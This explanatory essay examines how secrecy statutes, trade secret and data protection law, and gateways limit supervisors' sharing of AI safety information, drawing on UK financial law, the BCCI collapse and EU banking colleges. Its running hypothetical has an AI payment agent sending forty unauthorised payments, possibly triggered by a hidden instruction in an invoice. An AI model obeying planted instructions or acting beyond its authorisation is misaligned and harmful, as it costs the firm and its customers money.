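# How confidentiality rules stop supervisors from sharing safety information about AI

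## Why supervisors are bound to secrecy, and when they may share

Supervisors are public authorities, such as bank regulators, medicines agencies and the bodies that enforce AI law, that oversee firms or products and can demand information. They receive much of their information in confidence, and the law often punishes officials who repeat it, even to officials elsewhere in government. Legislators make specific exceptions to this duty of secrecy, and the wording of those exceptions often determines whether one supervisor can warn another about a dangerous product. A warning about AI may contain incident information (what went wrong or nearly did, to whom, why, and what anyone did about it) or capability information (what a model can do, especially the dangerous abilities that testers find).

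Suppose a British bank uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to pay suppliers' invoices. The agent sends forty payments that nobody authorised, and the bank reports this in confidence to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave. FCA staff suspect that the fault lies in the underlying model, which other companies use for different work, some of it in hospitals. They want to warn the authority responsible for the model, but they need to know whether confidentiality rules allow it.

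### The barriers

A confidentiality barrier is a legal or contractual rule that stops an authority from sharing safety information with another authority. The most direct kind is a secrecy statute, which puts a supervisor's staff under professional secrecy, a duty not to disclose what they learn in their work. Staff who breach this duty can often be prosecuted. The duty depends on how the supervisor obtained the information, so it covers routine facts and alarming ones equally. Banking law has many such statutes, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act puts a comparable duty on the authorities that enforce that Act.

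Trade secret protection depends on what the information is. A trade secret has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In the example, the instructions and safety settings that the developer wrote for the agent might qualify. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 lets owners sue people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose trade secrets, but it does not override laws that require or allow public authorities to disclose what businesses have given them. A supervisor with a clear legal power to share therefore runs little risk under the directive. Sharing is harder where legislators have put officials under a duty to keep trade secrets, as in the US Trade Secrets Act, which carries criminal penalties.

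Data protection law covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. Almost anything the controller does with the data counts as processing and needs a legal basis, which for a public authority is usually a task the law has given it. Purpose limitation also bars a controller that collected data for one purpose from using them for an incompatible one. The bank's report will probably name the employee who set up the agent and some of the people who received money. FCA staff can remove those names and still have a useful warning about the model, so data protection law is fairly easy to satisfy when they share information about a technical fault. It is much harder to satisfy when the harm is what an AI system did to one particular person.

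A non-disclosure agreement can also bind a supervisor to secrecy. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, usually depend on developers for access, and a developer can make confidentiality a condition. An institute that breaks the agreement risks being sued for damages and losing access to the next model. Losing access probably matters more to it than the lawsuit.

### A model statute: section 348

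Section 348 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is an example of a strict secrecy rule. It treats information as confidential if it relates to the business or other affairs of any person and the authority received it for the purposes of its functions under the Act. This applies whether the firm had to hand the information over or volunteered it. The section has no general exception for disclosures in the public interest, however serious the matter.

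The duty binds what the Act calls primary recipients: the FCA, the Bank of England (which supervises banks' soundness as the Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA), the Secretary of State, their present and former employees and contractors, and the auditors and experts they instruct. It also binds anyone who obtains the information from them, directly or indirectly, so it would apply to an AI authority that received the bank's report.

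Consent lifts the duty of confidentiality, but it may have to come from both the person who supplied the information and, if different, the person to whom it relates. The bank supplied the report, which relates to the bank and, arguably, to the developer whose model malfunctioned. The bank may well agree to a warning, but the developer has less to gain from one.

Section 348 does not protect information that has already lawfully become public, or a summary from which nobody could work out anything about a particular person or company. The FCA could therefore announce that AI agents at several banks had made unapproved payments. It could not name the model if that would identify the developer, even though the name is what the AI authority most needs.

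In its guidance *Information we can share*, the FCA takes the view that section 348 does not cover information it has created itself, such as its opinion on whether a firm complies with the rules or how risky the firm's business model is. So an official could presumably tell a colleague at the AI authority that the FCA now regards unsupervised payment agents as high-risk. But if the official explained why, they would begin to disclose the bank's own information, and the prohibition would apply again.

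Officials have personal reasons for caution, because sections 348 and 352 of the Act penalise unlawful disclosure but not withholding a useful warning. Under section 352, disclosing information in breach of section 348 is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. Misusing information received through a permitted route is a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of three months. The accused has a defence if they can prove they had no reason to suspect the information was confidential and took all reasonable precautions.

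### Gateways

A gateway is a provision that lets an authority disclose confidential information to a named recipient or for a named purpose. The model statute creates its gateways in section 349, *Exceptions from section 348*. A disclosure must help someone carry out a public function, and Treasury regulations must permit it. Public functions include similar functions under foreign law, so the exceptions can cover disclosures to authorities abroad. The Treasury may also require consents and restrict what recipients do with the information.

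Two schedules to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001* (the Disclosure Regulations) list the permitted recipients of confidential information and, for each, the functions that a disclosure may assist. Some entries are broad. Ofcom, the communications regulator, may receive information for its functions under any enactment. Others are very narrow, such as the entry for the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law but is listed only for matters concerning claims management services, the business of pursuing compensation on customers' behalf. The schedules also list the Gambling Commission, the Society of Lloyd's and the administrator of the emissions trading registry, but as of February 2025 they included no authority responsible for AI.

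According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024) on an amendment to the regulations, Schedule 1 covers information that falls under secrecy rules of EU origin, while Schedule 2 covers purely domestic matters. A supervisor may therefore find a recipient listed only in the schedule that doesn't cover the information it wants to share. Ofcom, for instance, is only in Schedule 2.

A list like this needs constant updating, and drafters make mistakes. The energy regulator was accidentally dropped from Schedule 2 in April 2012 and not restored until December. HM Treasury describes a much longer gap in the same memorandum. In April 2019 the FCA took over the regulation of claims management companies, but lawyers who did the same work stayed under their own professional regulators. When someone complained to the FCA about one of these lawyers, the FCA could not report it directly to the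 lawyer's regulator, because the relevant entry covered only a narrow class of information about fee caps. The FCA estimated that this happened at least once a month. The amendment that widened the entry took effect in January 2025, almost six years after the transfer.

Another gateway already allowed disclosure for disciplinary proceedings against solicitors and barristers, and the regulations as first made in 2001 extended it to possible future proceedings. HM Treasury did not explain why the FCA could not use this gateway to pass on a complaint about a lawyer's misconduct. Perhaps the complaints were too vague to qualify, or perhaps the FCA read its powers cautiously, as one would expect when its staff could face prison for disclosing too much.

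The widest gateway is in regulation 3, which, in the version in force since the end of 2020, lets a regulator disclose confidential information to anyone if this helps the regulator carry out its own public functions. The legal publisher Better Regulation reproduces that version in *Disclosure by and to the regulators, the Secretary of State*. HM Treasury calls this the "self-help gateway". The 2001 text also permitted disclosure to the Secretary of State to assist with that minister's functions, and to anyone for the purposes of a criminal investigation, in Britain or elsewhere.

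Parliament can override duties of secrecy altogether. Under section 350 of the Act, the tax authority may inform the FCA or the PRA for a stated purpose despite any duty of secrecy, whatever its source. The law firm Allen & Overy reported the FCA's position in *Full disclosure: where can documents disclosed to the regulator end up*. The FCA's view was that a gateway permits disclosure but does not require it, and that the Act does not oblige the FCA to consult the firm concerned. The FCA accepted that it could not use section 348 to refuse a request that the law compelled it to answer.

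EU banking law has much the same structure. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, set it out in its *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022), a checklist for judging the secrecy regimes of countries outside the EU. A recipient must itself be bound by professional secrecy and may use the information only for its own duties. This is purpose limitation again, here applied to supervisors' files in general. The checklist also includes originator control, which requires the recipient to consult the authority that supplied the information, or get its consent, before passing it on. If the information came from another member state, a supervisor needs the originating authority's express agreement before sharing it with, say, a parliamentary inquiry or an investigator of company law breaches, and the originating authority may limit its use. The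 conditions are tighter still for international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which may be sent only aggregate or anonymised information and must read anything further on the supervisor's premises.

### Four questions for any disclosure

A supervisor that wants to share something has to get through four questions:

1. May the holder disclose this information?
2. May the holder disclose it to this recipient?
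3. May the holder disclose it for this purpose?
4. May the recipient use it, or pass it on?

The bank's report is confidential because it concerns the bank's affairs and the FCA received it in the course of its work under the Act. Without consent, the FCA can share it only through a gateway, a legal exception that permits disclosure. FCA staff can make a gateway easier to find by first removing details the AI authority doesn't need, such as the payees' names and possibly the bank's name.

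Choosing the recipient is harder. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models by agreement with developers, is the nearest thing Britain has to an authority for them, but the schedules do not list it. It belongs to a government department headed by a Secretary of State, and the heading of regulation 3 still covers disclosures to the Secretary of State, so a government lawyer could argue that the FCA may share information with the institute. The gateway depends on public functions, however, and the Act's definition begins with functions that legislation confers, whereas the institute's testing rests on agreements. The definition is not exhaustive, so the argument might succeed, but few officials would want to risk prison by relying on it. The schedules also omit the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.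 Nearly all the foreign and EU recipients they list are financial authorities.

The purpose of a disclosure may decide whether it is allowed. If the FCA needs to know whether the model is at fault in order to supervise the bank, it can ask the institute, or even the developer, through the self-help gateway, because the disclosure serves the FCA's own functions. If the FCA already understands the fault and only wants to protect hospitals, the gateway seems not to apply, even though the same facts would go to the same person. An official could argue that the FCA still has a purpose of its own, since other banks may run the same model. It is doubtful how far the FCA would stretch the gateway in this way. The gateway was available throughout the years when the FCA felt unable to report lawyers to their regulators, yet the FCA still asked the Treasury for new legislation.

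If the report does reach the institute, its staff can study the fault, but section 348 then binds them too. They need consent or a gateway of their own before they can tell a hospital regulator or a counterpart abroad. The FCA may also have attached conditions on how the information is used. Under the 2001 wording, most recipients could depart from such conditions only with the consent of whoever disclosed the information, though ministers and the Bank of England were exempt.

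### The case for secrecy

Five arguments support these rules. Each is persuasive against publishing information but weaker against sharing it with another supervisor, which will usually be bound to secrecy too.

The most important reason for secrecy is candour. Firms tell supervisors things that supervisors would not have known to demand, such as doubts about their own systems or near misses, events that caused no harm but easily could have. The EU's Court of Justice relied on this reasoning in *Baumeister* (2018), holding that supervision depends on firms' confidence that the information they provide will in principle stay confidential. That case concerned a defrauded investor who wanted to see the German regulator's files, but the reasoning also applies to some extent to sharing with other supervisors, because a firm fears anyone who can fine it. A bank that expects its report on the agent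 to reach a second enforcement authority may write a shorter one. The size of this effect is hard to know, since nobody can count the reports that firms did not write. If the second authority promised not to punish the firm on the strength of its own report, most of this worry would go away, and the supervisor could still share the technical facts.

Leaks can also cause bank runs. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and by the next morning depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator of the time had been discussing the bank among themselves since August without causing a run, which began only after the public found out. Each extra recipient adds a possible leak, which is a reason to share the information with few people and to leave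 out the bank's name where they don't need it. Most AI incidents would not frighten depositors, but a flaw that let strangers empty accounts would.

Companies own their secrets. A developer may have spent a great deal on the methods behind its model, and the harm can't be undone once a competitor learns them. Another supervisor is not a competitor, so the developer's objection to sharing with one is strong only if that supervisor cannot keep a secret, for instance because its country has a broad freedom of information law or its government backs a rival company. The objection is also stronger for information about how a model works than for information about what it did. A firm would rather nobody heard that its agent paid the wrong people, but whether avoiding that embarrassment has commercial value is open to dispute.

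People under investigation also have rights. Many inquiries end without any finding, and early publicity can ruin someone who did nothing wrong. These rights also limit how authorities use information they get from each other, as *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) shows. Government inspectors had compelled Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer their questions, and prosecutors then put his answers before a jury. The European Court of Human Rights found that this use of the answers made the trial unfair, so the remedy is to limit how such answers are used. The FCA can describe a faulty model without handing over anyone's compelled testimony.

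Finally, some details are dangerous to reveal. If a hidden instruction in an invoice caused the agent to pay, publishing the instruction would teach thieves how to do it. Capability information is more dangerous still, because a full test report may show how to get a model to help with a weapon. Other supervisors often need such details most, because they cannot check their own sector for a flaw that nobody has described to them. But each copy adds to the risk of theft, especially if the supervisor holding it has weak computer security. Only this risk can justify withholding the full details from a fellow supervisor, at least until that supervisor can store them safely. A reasonable compromise is to let the supervisor read them on the holder's premises, as EU banking law arranges for international bodies.

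### Why a warning fails to arrive

When harm follows and it turns out that somebody in government knew, secrecy law is an obvious suspect. It is only one of four possible causes:

1. No authority received the information. The bank fixed its agent and told nobody.
2. The law forbade passing it on. The FCA had the report, but no gateway led to the AI authority and the firms refused consent.
3. The law allowed it but nobody did. A gateway was open, and FCA staff did not know of it, did not trust it, or did not think of the AI authority at all.
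4. An authority passed it on and the recipient did not act. The report reached the AI authority, which lacked the staff, the powers or the interest to follow it up.

These causes need different remedies. If a supervisor has no information to share, a new gateway won't help, but requiring firms to report might. If staff don't use a gateway they already have, legislators could require them to share, or the authority could write better guidance. Making sharing easier won't help if the recipient ignores the warnings it gets. One case can also have several causes, especially when several supervisors each hold part of the information, as happened with BCCI, the international bank that collapsed in 1991.

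The hardest distinction to draw is between a legal prohibition and a choice. Officials who withhold information tend to cite the law, and sometimes they sincerely but wrongly believe it forbids disclosure. Such mistakes belong with the unused gateways, because correcting them requires no change to the statute. The complaints about lawyers that the FCA did not forward are a borderline case. HM Treasury blamed the regulations, but the disciplinary gateway may have been open all along. A failure can be attributed to the law only if a rule forbade the disclosure and no gateway would have allowed it.

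## The collapse of BCCI: bank supervisors who each saw part of a fraud

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972 with money from Middle Eastern investors and Bank of America. Supervisors in several countries closed it on 5 July 1991, after its auditors had uncovered what Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer described to Parliament as the largest fraud in banking history (Hansard, 1992). Many authorities had known about parts of the fraud for years, and politicians in London and Washington later partly blamed secrecy laws.

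### A bank with no home supervisor

BCCI's parent was a Luxembourg holding company that owned two banks, BCCI SA in Luxembourg and BCCI Overseas in the Cayman Islands, but the group's senior managers worked in London. In September 1991, Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told Congress in *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI* that the group had spread to 69 countries and had about $20 billion in assets. Luxembourg did not supervise holding companies, so the group had no consolidated supervision, meaning that no authority examined the accounts of the whole group.

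Without consolidated supervision, an owner with banks under several supervisors can hide losses by shifting assets to whichever bank is about to be examined. Until 1987 BCCI also used two audit firms, one for each main bank, so neither firm saw both sets of books. The Cayman authorities did not regulate the banks they licensed, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 report by Senator John Kerry's subcommittee.

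That left the Bank of England, which then supervised banks in Britain. In June 1980 it refused to recognise BCCI SA as a bank but licensed it to take deposits. For foreign institutions, the Banking Act 1979 let it rely on the home supervisor's word that the managers were fit and prudent. It relied on Luxembourg's, although BCCI SA already did most of its business from Britain. The House of Lords, in *Three Rivers District Council v. Governor and Company of the Bank of England* (2001), set out this history when it allowed depositors to take the Bank to trial. (The claimants abandoned the case in 2005.)

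Luxembourg's supervisors were unhappy with the arrangement too. In 1985 they suggested that BCCI put its British branches into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor. The Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later told MPs, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December the Bank's examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One reported that the offices were BCCI's real head office and that the Bank was effectively its main supervisor, but the Bank did not take on the role.

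Luxembourg estimated that 98 per cent of the group's business lay outside its jurisdiction. It pressed instead for a supervisory college, a standing group of the authorities that supervise one international firm. Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland first met in April 1988 according to *The Regulators*, or in May according to a Treasury minister's answer in Hansard (1991). The minister said that BCCI's appointment of a single auditor, Price Waterhouse, in late 1987 had made the college easier to set up. Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands joined later. The members could now share information, but none was responsible for supervising the whole group.

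### Who knew what

BCCI's most damaging secret in the United States was that it controlled an American banking group. In 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed CCAH, a company with wealthy Middle Eastern shareholders, to buy the Washington group later named First American. The shareholders and their lawyers had assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI was not financing the purchase. Ten years later the Federal Reserve's investigators established that many of the shareholders were fronts for BCCI, which had lent them money they never had to repay and held their shares as security.

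The CIA had worked out the essentials by 1985. According to *The BCCI Affair*, the summary of the same Senate report, it told the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, but not the Federal Reserve, the agency responsible for First American. In the same year, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked the CIA about Ghaith Pharaon, a BCCI shareholder who wanted to buy a bank in California. The CIA reported nothing against him, although it had already written a memorandum on BCCI's plan to acquire American banks. The Senate investigators suspected that nobody had connected Pharaon with that memorandum. He was buying the California bank for BCCI, and its failure in 1992 cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $130 million to $140 million.

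In September 1988 a BCCI officer explained the secret ownership of First American to an undercover customs agent, who was recording him. A month later federal prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, indicted BCCI for laundering drug money. That December an agent of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told a Federal Reserve official about an allegation that BCCI owned First American. The Federal Reserve asked First American's own managers, accepted their denials, and concluded in February 1989 that nothing was irregular. IRS agents later said they had offered witnesses to the official, who had asked for documents instead. The official did not remember the offer. The Federal Reserve did not obtain the recording until December 1990, about six months after prosecutors made it public by using it at a trial.

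The European supervisors had more information and did little with it. At the college's first meeting, they discussed BCCI's very large loans with its managers and auditors. CCAH also came up, and Luxembourg's note of the meeting described it as a stepping stone for BCCI into the United States. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the British inquiry, found that nobody examined the loans in detail or asked when BCCI would reduce them. The supervisors also considered inviting American authorities to join. Abedi's deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, objected that such a large college would be unmanageable, and the Federal Reserve never became a member. In spring 1989, Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the biggest borrowers were not even paying interest.

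Late in 1989 a foreign supervisor told the Federal Reserve informally that some CCAH shareholders had loans from BCCI. When the Federal Reserve asked for more information, the supervisor said he was having difficulty obtaining it. The two American accounts differ on who he was. Corrigan and colleagues identify him as a Luxembourg official, while *The Regulators* attributes both the tip and the reply to the Bank of England. The Senate investigators accused the Bank of delaying a full American investigation by about eight months.

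The reply is almost identical in both accounts, so they probably describe the same exchange, and the Federal Reserve is more likely to know whom its own staff had asked. If the Federal Reserve's account is right, the Senate report loses its main evidence that the Bank of England evaded a direct request. Both authorities still deserve criticism, because they had heard about CCAH in 1988 and neither fully informed the Federal Reserve.

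Robert Morgenthau, the district attorney in Manhattan, did more to help. He had been investigating BCCI since 1989, and in autumn 1990 his office told the Federal Reserve that a Price Waterhouse report described large loans secured by CCAH shares. Price Waterhouse at first refused to show the report, but BCCI relented, and on 10 December a Federal Reserve official read it in BCCI's London office. The loans came to more than $1 billion, and the borrowers were not repaying them. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation within four weeks.

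By then the Bank of England had known for months that BCCI was in serious trouble. On 18 April 1990 Price Waterhouse had told it that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful" and that nobody could yet tell how far the fraud went. The Bank backed a rescue in which the government and ruling family of Abu Dhabi put in new capital, raising their stake from about 30 to 77 per cent, and Price Waterhouse signed the accounts. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, later told MPs that individual acts of fraud had not proved fraud throughout BCCI, and that even a hint from the Bank of England would have been "the kiss of death". In March 1991 the Bank used its statutory powers to order Price Waterhouse to investigate. The auditors reported in late June, and the Bank moved to close BCCI less than two weeks later.

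BCCI's books stood at $16 billion at the time, a minister told the Commons on 6 November (Hansard 1992). Its 25 British branches held £1.85 billion in deposits, including £240 million belonging to British residents. The minister expected creditors around the world to recover 30 to 40 per cent of their money, even with a contribution of at least $1.2 billion from Abu Dhabi. That settlement needed the agreement of creditors with claims of $7 billion, so his forecast implied losses of more than $4 billion. The liquidators eventually recovered a good deal more, but it took them about two decades.

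### What the law allowed

Bank secrecy obliges a bank to keep its customers' affairs from outsiders, so it may limit what a supervisor can collect. It is separate from the professional secrecy that binds the supervisor's staff.

A 1976 Cayman Islands law made it a crime to reveal a bank customer's confidential affairs without authority, or even to try to learn about them. Bankers in Luxembourg also faced criminal penalties for disclosure. BCCI took advantage of such rules by keeping the papers on its American shareholdings outside the United States, in files that apparently even its auditors could not see. When the Federal Reserve asked the Cayman supervisor about CCAH, he said he had no relevant records.

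In Britain, the Banking Act 1987 imposed professional secrecy in much the same way as section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act does now. Under section 82, Bank of England staff who disclosed information about anyone's affairs without consent could go to prison for up to two years. But section 84 permitted some disclosures, including to foreign authorities with functions like the Bank's. Section 47 protected auditors who reported a client to the Bank in good faith, though neither section required anyone to disclose information.

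European law went further. Article 7 of the First Banking Directive, adopted in 1977, required supervisors of a bank that operated in several member states to share information that would help them supervise it. Article 12 imposed professional secrecy but exempted these exchanges. It also restricted how supervisors could use confidential information, an early form of purpose limitation. So throughout the 1980s the law allowed, and to a large extent required, supervisors in London and Luxembourg to exchange information about BCCI.

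The leading case on Article 12, *Hillegom v Hillenius*, was about disclosure to a court. In July 1981 the Dutch municipality of Hillegom deposited 600,000 guilders with a bank that became insolvent three months later. The municipality believed that the Dutch central bank had supervised the bank badly, and summoned a central bank official, Mr Hillenius, as a witness. He refused to answer some of the questions. The *Opinion of Advocate General* (1985), which advised the European Court of Justice, concluded that professional secrecy applies even to testimony in a civil court, because supervisors would otherwise not receive the information they need. National law could still make exceptions. The Court took a similar view that December and left Dutch judges to weigh the search for truth against confidentiality. The Advocate General thought, however, that supervisors obviously needed to exchange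 information with each other.

The directive did not help with authorities outside the European Community. The United States was a particular problem because its supervisors could not promise to keep foreign information confidential if Congress demanded it. Corrigan and colleagues warned that this might make foreign governments less willing to share information, or legally unable to. But supervisors from the main industrial countries reported that many bank supervisors faced no legal constraint on informing their foreign counterparts, and that the obstacles between banking and securities supervisors were worse. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published their paper, *Exchanges of Information Between Banking and Securities Supervisors* (1990), in April 1990, the month of the BCCI rescue.

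Secrecy also made it harder for American authorities to share information with each other. In February 1990 two Federal Reserve lawyers went to Tampa to ask what the criminal investigation had found about CCAH. The IRS had written a report but did not hand it over. The Federal Reserve officials attributed this to witness safety and to the secrecy of grand juries, the panels of citizens that decide whether to indict. According to *The Regulators*, a prosecutor said the report contained nothing relevant and then kept refusing to provide it, without explaining why. In New York, Morgenthau's office signed an agreement to share information with the Federal Reserve, and a court order gave the Federal Reserve access to some of the material from a state grand jury.

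### How far secrecy was to blame

Bingham heard evidence from more than 200 witnesses and delivered his report in July 1992. He had no power to compel anyone to testify, and his task was to judge only the British authorities. His report is therefore a better guide to what the Bank of England did with its information than to whether Luxembourg or Cayman law stopped anyone from sharing.

Bingham's main criticisms concerned judgement. According to the Chancellor's summary in Hansard, he found that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long and should have pursued its leads more vigorously. He also thought Price Waterhouse and the majority shareholders should have told the Bank more and told it sooner. One MP read out his conclusion that the Bank had not pursued the truth "with the rigour that BCCI's market reputation justified". Bingham believed firm action on the group's structure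 might have prevented part of the fraud or exposed it much earlier.

He did treat secrecy as a problem, but chiefly where it concealed a bank's business from its supervisors. He thought the most important lesson was that the law should forbid group structures that do this. He found no substantial flaws in the new European rules for banks and wanted no radical change to British law. The Independent quoted his view that the Bank had "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act", in one instance because its own staff gave it mistaken legal advice. He was writing about the power to revoke a bank's licence, but officials can misread a secrecy law in the same way.

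Warnings fail when no authority receives the information, when the law forbids passing it on, when the law allows it but nobody does, or when the recipient fails to act. In BCCI's case, failure to act did the most damage. The Federal Reserve heard the allegation about First American in December 1988, the college heard in 1989 that major borrowers were not paying interest, and the Bank of England learned of fraud in April 1990. Closing a bank also hurts its depositors, and a rescue might have saved their money. That is a reasonable defence of the Bank of England's conduct in the spring of 1990, but not of the years in which it declined to become lead supervisor.

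Another reason information went unshared was that people failed to use lawful routes. Nobody has shown that any law stopped the CIA from telling the Federal Reserve what it told the Treasury, and the Senate investigators thought the omission was inadvertent. The Federal Reserve could have obtained the Tampa recording as soon as it became public. Price Waterhouse could have gone to the Bank of England years earlier under section 47.

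Supervisors also lacked a great deal of information because BCCI's managers lied to them and forged documents. Bank secrecy made this easier, and this was probably the greatest harm that secrecy law did. There is much less evidence that professional secrecy stopped a supervisor from passing on something it already knew. The most likely example is the Tampa report, but even there, accounts differ about why it wasn't passed on. The foreign supervisor who gave the Federal Reserve so little in 1990 may have had legal worries, but he had already been willing to talk informally.

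### The repairs

In July 1992 the Basel Committee, in which the bank supervisors of the main industrial countries agree common standards, issued four minimum standards for international banks:

1. A capable home supervisor must oversee the whole group on a consolidated basis.
2. A bank that wants to open an establishment abroad needs the consent of both its home supervisor and the host country's supervisor.
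3. Supervisors must have the right to obtain information from a bank's establishments abroad.
4. If a bank does not meet these standards, the host supervisor may restrict its operations or refuse to let it in.

BCCI would have failed the first standard. The standards were not law, but they gave host supervisors an agreed reason to turn such a bank away. In a 1991 act, Congress had already made consolidated home supervision a condition for foreign banks entering the United States.

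The British government also asked its European partners to look again at the confidentiality provisions in the banking directives. The result was Directive 95/26/EC of June 1995, which covered insurers and investment firms as well as banks.

The directive required supervisors to refuse a licence if a firm's close links with other companies or people prevented effective supervision. Close links included control and holdings of 20 per cent or more. Supervisors also had to refuse if the obstacle was the law of a non-EU country that governed one of those companies or people. A bank could therefore no longer expect a licence if foreign secrecy rules hid part of its group from supervisors. A related provision required a firm to have its head office in the same member state as its registered office. BCCI SA, registered in Luxembourg but managed from London, could not have met that condition.

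The directive also allowed member states to let supervisors share confidential information with more bodies, such as the authorities that oversee auditors and liquidators and those that investigate breaches of company law. It attached conditions of secrecy, purpose limitation and originator control, which current EU banking law retains. This wider sharing would have made little difference to BCCI before its collapse, since supervisors in London and Luxembourg could already share information with each other and the directive gave the Federal Reserve no new right to information.

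Auditors had been free to speak and had mostly kept quiet, so the 1995 directive obliged them to report. They had to tell the supervisor promptly if they found a serious breach of the law or a threat to the firm's survival, or if they were going to refuse to certify the accounts or express reservations about them. The duty also covered what they learned while auditing companies closely linked to the firm through control. An auditor who reported in good faith did not breach any duty of confidentiality. According to *The BCCI Affair*, Price Waterhouse knew by the end of 1987 that BCCI's records were inadequate, and so had ample reason to conclude that it could not properly certify the accounts. Under the 1995 rules, it would have had to tell the supervisor if it had refused to certify them.

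## Supervisory colleges for banks after 2008

The college that supervisors improvised for BCCI was voluntary, and no member was responsible for supervising the whole group. In November 2008, two months after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, G20 leaders called for a college for every major international bank. EU law made colleges compulsory for European banking groups from the end of 2010. The law also lifted almost all secrecy between college members, so these colleges give some idea of what supervisors tell each other when they are allowed to share information.

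### How a college works

Each college has a home supervisor and several host supervisors. The home supervisor, which EU law calls the consolidating supervisor, oversees the group as a whole. For the largest groups in the euro area, this is the European Central Bank (ECB). The hosts supervise the group's foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies. In a country where the group has only branches, which are offices of the parent bank itself, the local supervisor joins the college if the branches are significant.

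The legal basis is Article 116 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), usually called the Capital Requirements Directive. The home supervisor must set up the college. It chairs the meetings and decides who attends each one. It must tell all members beforehand what a meeting will cover and report the outcome to them afterwards. The EBA also takes part, with the status of a supervisor.

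Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025), the home supervisor first maps the banking group, recording every company and branch, who supervises it, and how much it matters to the group and to its host country. One measure of a subsidiary's importance is whether it holds more than 2 per cent of the host country's deposits. The home supervisor uses the map to identify whom to invite to the college.

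The members then draw up a written agreement covering what they will exchange, how often and over which secure channels, how they will treat confidential information, and what observers may see. They must also agree in advance what would count as a seriously damaging event for the banking group, and what they would tell each other if one happened. This is sensible because a supervisor in the middle of a crisis can easily decide that the news is not yet bad enough to share.

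Most of the college's work follows an annual cycle. Each supervisor assesses its own part of the group, and the members exchange figures on capital, liquidity, asset quality, funding, profitability and concentration of risk. The home supervisor combines the results into a risk assessment of the whole group. The members use this assessment to try to agree on how much capital the group and each subsidiary must hold.

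Under Article 113 of the directive, they have four months to reach this joint decision. If they fail, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host decides for its own subsidiary, after considering the others' views. Any of them can take the dispute to the EBA before the deadline, and the EBA can impose a settlement. Under Article 117, a supervisor can also go to the EBA if another has failed to pass on essential information. This remedy is limited because the supervisor must first find out that the information exists.

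### Secrecy inside the college and outside it

Article 53 of the European Union's directive binds everyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor to professional secrecy, but lets supervisors exchange information with each other. Article 54 limits their use of this information, mainly to checking that banks meet their obligations, imposing penalties and defending their decisions in court. Article 56 also allows information to be shared with others, including auditors, liquidators and the supervisors of other financial firms.

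Article 116 confirms that these secrecy rules do not prevent members of a college from exchanging confidential information within it. The Commission's regulation goes further and requires members to give each other all the information they need for their functions, whoever it came from.

Authorities outside the EU can join a college as observers only if all the supervisors concerned consider their secrecy rules at least equivalent to the EU's, so a single sceptical member can keep an authority out. The EBA helps members reach a common view by assessing each regime against its 2022 checklist, which includes purpose limitation and originator control. The country's law must also make clear which information is confidential and who may receive it, and the duty of secrecy must bind current and former staff, outside auditors and experts.

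The EBA also looks at the penalties for breaching confidentiality and asks for evidence that the country has successfully enforced them. Its updated guidelines extended the assessments beyond banking supervision to the rules on payment services, failing banks and money laundering, according to a press release (EBA, 2022). By December 2025, the authorities that had passed included some in Australia, China, Montenegro, Peru, Serbia and the United Kingdom (EBA, 2025). As China's inclusion shows, the EBA assesses only whether an authority can keep information secret, regardless of whether its government is friendly.

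An authority that nobody has assessed usually stays outside a college, however good its laws. This also happens in a second set of colleges, which EU authorities run to coordinate supervision against money laundering. The EBA's *Report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges in 2024-25* (2025) counted 258 of them at the end of May 2025. Only 57 had an observer from outside the EU, up from 41 at the end of 2023. The EBA attributed the low number partly to missing assessments, and three lead supervisors complained that this kept out observers they considered important. A few invited unassessed authorities as guests instead, a status that a college normally gives to the bank it supervises.

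This is a real confidentiality barrier, but removing it is mostly administrative work. For example, the EBA's experts found the Australian anti-money-laundering authority's confidentiality rules equivalent to the EU's in March 2025, and the EBA's board approved the finding in July.

### What counts as confidential

Secrecy rules cover only confidential information, which the EU's financial directives do not define. The leading case on what counts as confidential is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Baumeister* (2018), in which a defrauded investor wanted to see the German supervisor's files.

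The Court held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and disclosing it would be likely to harm the person who supplied it, a third party or the proper functioning of supervision. The supervisor must apply this test when someone asks for the information, regardless of how it classified the information on receipt.

Business secrets normally lose their protection once they are five years old, unless the party relying on secrecy shows that they are still essential to its own or someone else's commercial position. This rule does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's own methods and strategy.

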